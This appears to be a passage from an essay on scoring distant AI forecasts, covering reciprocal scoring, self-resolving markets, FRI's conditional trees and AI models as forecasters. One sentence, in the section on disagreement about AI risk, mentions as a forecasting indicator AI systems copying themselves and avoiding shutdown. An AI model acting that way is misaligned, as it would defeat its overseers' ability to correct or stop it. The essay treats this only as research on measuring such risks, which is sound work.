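| Group | Error, middle estimate | Error, all five estimates | Median minutes spent |
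|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored on closeness to the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the middle estimate, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat no scoring. Given the sampling error, though, reciprocal scoring could actually be worse than scoring on outcomes by about 0.1, which is more than half of its advantage over no scoring. With all five estimates included, reciprocal scoring was slightly worse than scoring on outcomes (p = 0.03).

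The experiment also tested a method related to reciprocal scoring. Participants tried to match a panel of superforecasters, whereas in reciprocal scoring two groups of skilled forecasters predict each other. Participants were also told that, because superforecasters are very accurate, the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The result is good evidence that people work harder when they are scored on matching a respected panel than when they aren't scored. It can't show whether two groups predicting each other would accurately forecast events decades away, where neither has a track record.

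The second experiment used the two-team design. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how the total would change if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or packages of policies. The teams worked for two weeks without contact with each other. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the most benefit from a package of a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order, which the median forecasts suggested would save over 40,000 lives that year.

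Later research supported some of the rankings, including the low ones for contact tracing and for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The teams' forecasts of total deaths were much too low. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the country reported nearly 379,000. Their forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and deaths had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Scoring the teams against each other could not have revealed this error, because both expected too few deaths.

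In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference at 15%. Seven also said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". The model predicts this pull towards a shared estimate, though the effect seems to have been modest.

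### Predicting other people's views of distant risks

In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues propose pairing each long-range question with a second one about the other team's median, which they call "shadowing". Forecasters would learn within days how well they did on the second question. They assume that this would keep forecasters careful and slow the decline in accuracy over longer horizons. By the report's illustrative numbers, which are guesses, forecasts 25 years ahead would keep 59% of their short-range accuracy under intersubjective scoring and 24% under ordinary scoring. Forecasters learn from the quick feedback whether they understand their colleagues, but it can't correct a mistaken belief about AI that their colleagues share.

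The XPT put part of this plan into practice. FRI offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. It wanted to find out whether skill at predicting others' forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting.

So far, scoring forecasters against each other has only shown how skill at predicting others' views relates to people's own opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the tournament participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues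 (2025) add that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Those participants also made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues see this as a sign that people look for evidence to confirm their views when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback.

People often assume that others think as they do. In a group where most estimates are low, someone with a low estimate will then predict the group well without knowing any more about the risk. This is a simpler explanation of the results than that the lower estimates are more trustworthy. The tournament's short-run accuracy scores don't favour the lower estimates either.

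### Paying against a later forecast

Other designs compare each forecast with a later, better-informed one. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give a probability. The market has a fixed chance of closing after each forecast, so if that chance is 5%, it lasts for 20 forecasts on average. Most participants are then paid for how much closer they moved the market to the final forecast, which stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen all the others.

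The payment uses a logarithmic score. Suppose the market is at 20% when a forecaster arrives and ends at 40%. Moving it to 35% earns about 0.10 points, while moving it to 10% loses about 0.21. If everyone repeats the first number, nobody earns anything. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because too little new information arrives after them to make the final forecast a good substitute for the truth, and because they might gain by misleading the person who makes it. The closing time is random, so nobody knows in advance who will be in this group.

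Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, given enough informed participants and some demanding assumptions. Everyone must be fully rational, start from the same prior beliefs and know that the others do too. Each possible piece of private evidence must lead to a different probability, so that others can work out what a forecaster saw. Forecasters' evidence must also be independent once the outcome is known. If we knew that AGI would arrive by 2040, for example, seeing one forecaster's evidence should not help us predict another's. AGI forecasters read the same papers and benchmark results, and often disagree about basic assumptions. If they all rely on one misleading benchmark, the final forecast will contain the same mistake as the earlier ones.

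In a chained question, each group of forecasters predicts the next group's forecast, and the last group predicts the actual outcome. With five-year steps, for example, today's forecasters predict the forecast of 2031, and the forecasters of 2031 predict that of 2036. At a 5% discount rate, a prize loses only about a fifth of its value over five years. If every group is honest and rational, the chain preserves accuracy, because a forecaster's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make later. This holds for probabilities, such as the chance of AGI by 2040, but not necessarily for median dates.

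Later groups will also have seen five more years of AI progress, which gives a chain an advantage over scoring that ends within days. But an error can persist from one group to the next. Suppose the panel now gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2040, and a forecaster who believes 60% expects the panel to move halfway to 60% by 2031. To get the best expected score, the forecaster should report 45%. If the panel is unlikely to move, the best report is 30%, even if the forecaster is right.

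### When the whole group is wrong

Agreement between forecasters can stand in for truth when they make different mistakes. Each forecast is the sum of the truth, an error *b* that everyone shares, and a personal error. Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with another group's median, so the truth and *b* cancel out and only the personal errors remain. It can therefore reduce careless individual mistakes, but it gives the same scores whether *b* is zero or 20 years.

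For AI, *b* has probably been large. The XPT's superforecasters, for example, gave only a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad. If an organizer had paid someone who believed 50% for closeness to the superforecasters' figure, reporting 50% would have brought a squared penalty of 0.23, and copying the group would have brought none. Scored against the actual outcome, 50% would have been the better forecast, with a penalty of 0.25 compared with 0.95 for copying the group.

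A similar dispute is still open. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. An organizer could test whether the groups understand each other by asking each to predict the other's answer, but even if both did so perfectly, we still wouldn't know which group to believe.

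Choosing panel members for their recent accuracy on AI questions would probably improve forecasts a few years ahead. The benefit for more distant forecasts is less clear, because forecasters' short-run scores in the XPT had little relation to their long-run views.

Shadowing could at least reveal when forecasters suspect the group is wrong, because they give their own view as well as their prediction of the group's. If many of them believed AGI would arrive in 2032 but expected the other team to say 2045, the organizer would have a reason to doubt the group's public estimate. This depends on forecasters reporting their own views honestly and carefully, and shadowing still offers no prompt reward for doing so when the date is distant.

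## Replacing a distant question with nearer ones

Organizers can also ask about earlier events that bear on the distant outcome. They can then score forecasters on real outcomes within a few years. The hard part is finding nearer questions whose answers would change a forecast of the distant outcome.

### How a conditional tree works

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that FRI developed for finding such questions. A conditional tree is a branching set of nearer-term events, with a probability for each event and a forecast of the distant outcome at the end of each branch.

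The organizer defines the distant outcome and then interviews experts for about an hour each. Each expert estimates the chance of the outcome and names events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly change that estimate. The expert must think each event has at least a 10% chance of happening. The expert then picks the best event, estimates the chance of the distant outcome again supposing that event happened, and does the same for later dates.

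Question writers then turn these rough ideas into questions that can be resolved. "Major progress in interpretability", for example, needs a test of what counts as major. Finally, forecasters estimate the chance of each event *c*, and the chance of the distant outcome *U* if *c* happens. Together with their current estimate of *U*, these numbers determine the chance of *U* if *c* doesn't happen.

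The organizer ranks the questions by value of information, which McCaslin and colleagues define as

VOI = P(*c*) × D(P(*U*|*c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U*|not *c*), P(*U*)).

Here D measures how far a new probability *q* is from the old one *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The result is how much a forecaster expects their logarithmic score on *U* to improve from learning the answer to *c*. An event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen usually has a low value.

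Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2045 a 50% chance, and an indicator has a 40% chance of occurring by 2030. The forecast would rise to 71% if the indicator occurs and fall to 36% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, since 0.4 × 71% + 0.6 × 36% = 50%. The expected Brier score is 0.25 now. After 2030 it would be 0.4 × 0.71 × 0.29 + 0.6 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.22.

The indicator's value of information is 0.060 on FRI's measure. Learning for certain whether AGI will arrive by 2045 would be worth 0.693, so the indicator is expected to remove about 8.7% of the forecaster's uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues report this percentage as their main result because it allows comparisons between people who start with very different forecasts.

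### The case study on extinction risk

FRI tested the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, not on AGI dates. It interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters, and used their answers to write 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged the questions' value of information, first spending about a minute on each question and later about 20 minutes on each one in a shortlist. For comparison, they rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet play money.

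Tree questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions due by then (p = .025). For questions due later, the ratio was eleven, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10). The table shows how much uncertainty about extinction each question was expected to remove. The last column comes from a separate panel of 11 experts worried about AI, four to six of whom answered each question.

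| Question | Source | Due | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response doesn't reduce the risk | Tree | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting or moving freely | Tree | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Tree | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
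| No AGI exists that passes tests of both ability and alignment (acting as intended) | Tree | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor | Platform | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | Platform | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI autonomously buys over $1 million of goods or services a year | Tree | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

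The ratio of nine compares two small numbers, since a tree question due by 2030 was expected to remove, on average, only 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty. The comparison also favoured the tree questions, because people wrote the platform questions for their own interest and not to shed light on extinction.

With so few judges, one person can change the results. Most of the score for the second question in the table comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question scored 25% of the maximum for that person and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. Without that one answer, the overall ratio for 2030 would fall from nine to about six.

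The judges' starting estimates weren't stable either. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, the superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, because two of them roughly quadrupled their estimates. For most of the tree questions, the change expected if the event happened was smaller than this rise.

The value of information also depends on what a person already believes. The experts would have learned most from whether an aligned AGI exists by 2070, while the superforecasters expected to learn little from it. The questions could rank differently again if the goal were to forecast when AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely either way would learn little about that risk from a question about human-level intelligence, but could learn a great deal from it about AGI's arrival date.

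The experts expected to learn about nine times as much from the questions due between 2040 and 2070 as from those due by 2030 (5.9% against 0.63%). If the same is true of AGI, the most informative questions will be long-dated and have many of the incentive problems the trees are meant to avoid.

The 13 tree questions that FRI rated in full are due in 2030 at the earliest. A few of the original 75 were due in 2026 or 2027, including one on whether AI would write published academic reviews and commercial apps. FRI dropped those after the one-minute round, so their answers would provide little evidence about the final ranking.

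### The link that nobody scores

Forecasters using a tree must judge how likely the nearer event is and what it would imply about the distant outcome. In 2030, the organizer can score only the first judgment. Suppose three forecasters all give the nearer event a 40% chance and it occurs. One moves to 71% for AGI by 2045, another moves to 90%, and the third stays at 50%. All three receive the same Brier score of 0.36 on the nearer event, and nobody can tell which of them interpreted it best until the AGI question resolves, in 2045 at the latest.

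A mistaken link can make the long-range forecast worse. If the indicator is irrelevant and the chance of AGI by 2045 is 50% either way, a forecaster who moves to 71% or 36% depending on the indicator raises their expected Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.28. That increase is as large as the improvement they expected from a correct link. Trees therefore reduce the feedback problem without removing it, because forecasters can test their understanding of the next few years of AI but still have to guess how those years bear on the more distant future.

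Asking a separate question about the link between an indicator and the distant outcome doesn't speed up the feedback. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) hosts FRI's extinction question, four indicators, and a pair of questions for each indicator, which ask about extinction if the indicator happens and if it doesn't. The series runs until July 2100. Even then, only one question in each pair can be scored, because the indicator will either have happened or not.

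McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their forecasts as they predicted. That would test whether people know what would change their minds, but someone could update exactly as planned and still be wrong about how the 2030 questions relate to the final outcome. FRI could learn more about skill at conditional forecasting from subjects where the final outcome comes sooner, such as baseball games, on which it has also tried the method.

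There is some reason to doubt this skill, because the superforecasters often gave impossible combinations of probabilities at first. An example is a 2% chance of extinction overall but a 50% chance of an event that would make extinction 10% likely, which alone implies a 5% chance of extinction. FRI's survey software asked them to correct such answers. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* treats inconsistencies as useful, because working through the branches can show people that their first estimate was careless. In its example, a forecaster who starts at 10% finds that their own conditional estimates imply 13%.

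Reciprocal scoring could provide the missing reward for working out how much the indicator should change AGI forecasts. Two teams would each predict the other's median forecast for AGI by 2045 if the indicator occurs, and again if it doesn't. Forecasters would be paid now for how accurately they predict those medians, and in 2030 for their accuracy on the indicator. FRI's study came close to this because the superforecasters also estimated the experts' answers, but they received a fixed sum for completing the survey.

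This combination would still reward forecasters for a mistake they share about the link between the indicator and AGI. It might work better to chain the questions, so that after the indicator resolves, the organizer compares the earlier conditional forecasts with a new panel's forecast. If the indicator occurs and the new panel in 2031 gives a 65% chance of AGI by 2045, the forecaster who said 71% would score better than the one who said 50%.

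### How much disagreement nearer questions can settle

Another FRI project looked for near-term questions that would bring two opposing groups closer together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

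The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Even the best question would do little to narrow the expected gap between the two sides, for a mathematical reason. Suppose both sides give an event a 20% chance. A concerned forecaster now at 25% would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. A skeptic now at 1% would move to 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues use these figures to illustrate a question at least 5% as informative to each person as being told the final outcome. The gap would be about 3 points if the event happened and 29 if it didn't. Weighted by the 20% chance, the average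 is 24 points, the same as today.

If two people agree on the chance of a nearer event, they can't expect its outcome to narrow the percentage-point gap between their distant forecasts on average. They would have to disagree about the nearer event too, but the concerned and skeptical groups disagreed mostly about what comes later. Both expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. However, the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

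The 5% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to AGI dates. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive often disagree about the next few years as well, so nearer questions could do more to settle that dispute. It would still be unclear how much a good record on those questions should increase trust in someone's longer-range forecasts, a question the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open in its summary of the project.

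One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Asking this could be a sensible way to learn from people who have studied new evidence. But a forecast that depends on the group's opinion can repeat the group's mistakes, as with reciprocal scoring.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast estimates how likely an outcome is if some event happens, but it doesn't measure whether the event causes the outcome. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, gives an example in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. It asked Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion, with and without a US law pausing the training of advanced AI. The model gave 62% with the law and 8% without it. In the model's reasoning, Congress would pass such a law only after a severe shock, which would also make the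 damage more likely. A reader who took the gap as the law's effect would wrongly conclude that a pause causes disasters.

The superforecasters' answers on aligned AGI show something similar. Their average estimate of extinction risk is slightly lower if no aligned AGI exists by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all, rather than believing that failing to align AI makes people safer.

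An indicator can help predict the date of AGI without affecting it, just as a falling barometer helps to predict rain. Causation matters more when someone uses the tree to choose a policy. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why the experts thought a harmful AI incident would make extinction more likely, when it might also push governments to act. The incident could be evidence that the world is dangerous and still reduce the danger by prompting that response.

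### Can AI systems do this work?

Trees take a lot of labour. FRI needed more than 20 interviews, and the superforecasters had to consider 16 scenarios to combine four yes-or-no questions. Ten questions would produce 1,024 scenarios. AI systems could take over much of this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that about 3.9% of its automatically written questions had to be annulled, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus. In a small contest in 2023, participants rated questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as more informative on average than questions written by people.

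AI systems are also close to professionals on ordinary forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). But Alexander reported in November 2026 that AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier, apparently because they partly misunderstood the task. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters but expected them to improve gradually, and expected results from a new benchmark within a few months.

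Researchers can test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete, by loading a saved game, changing one thing and playing on. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) piloted this in *ForecastBench-Sim*, giving one civilization a new form of government or 500 extra gold. Telling nine AI models about the change improved their forecasts a little on average. A tenth, Claude Opus 4.5, did much worse when told about the new government, with a Brier score of 0.360 against a baseline of 0.169. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Lee and colleagues present these tests as demonstrations, so the results are weak evidence about any one model.

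*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a larger Freeciv test by a different group, found that most of 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted the direction of a change's effect better than chance but were poor at predicting its size. With a full view of the game, nine of the 11 would have predicted size better by assuming no effect. The models reacted about as strongly to irrelevant changes as to real ones. In a tree, a model with this weakness might know that an indicator makes AGI more likely but raise its forecast to 90% when it should raise it to 71%.

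These game results concern the effects of deliberate changes, whereas a tree usually requires estimates of what an event reveals about the world. Lee and colleagues describe how simulated games could test such estimates too, but they haven't yet released questions of that kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard updated weekly, already includes AI models' estimates of how real-world catastrophic risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.
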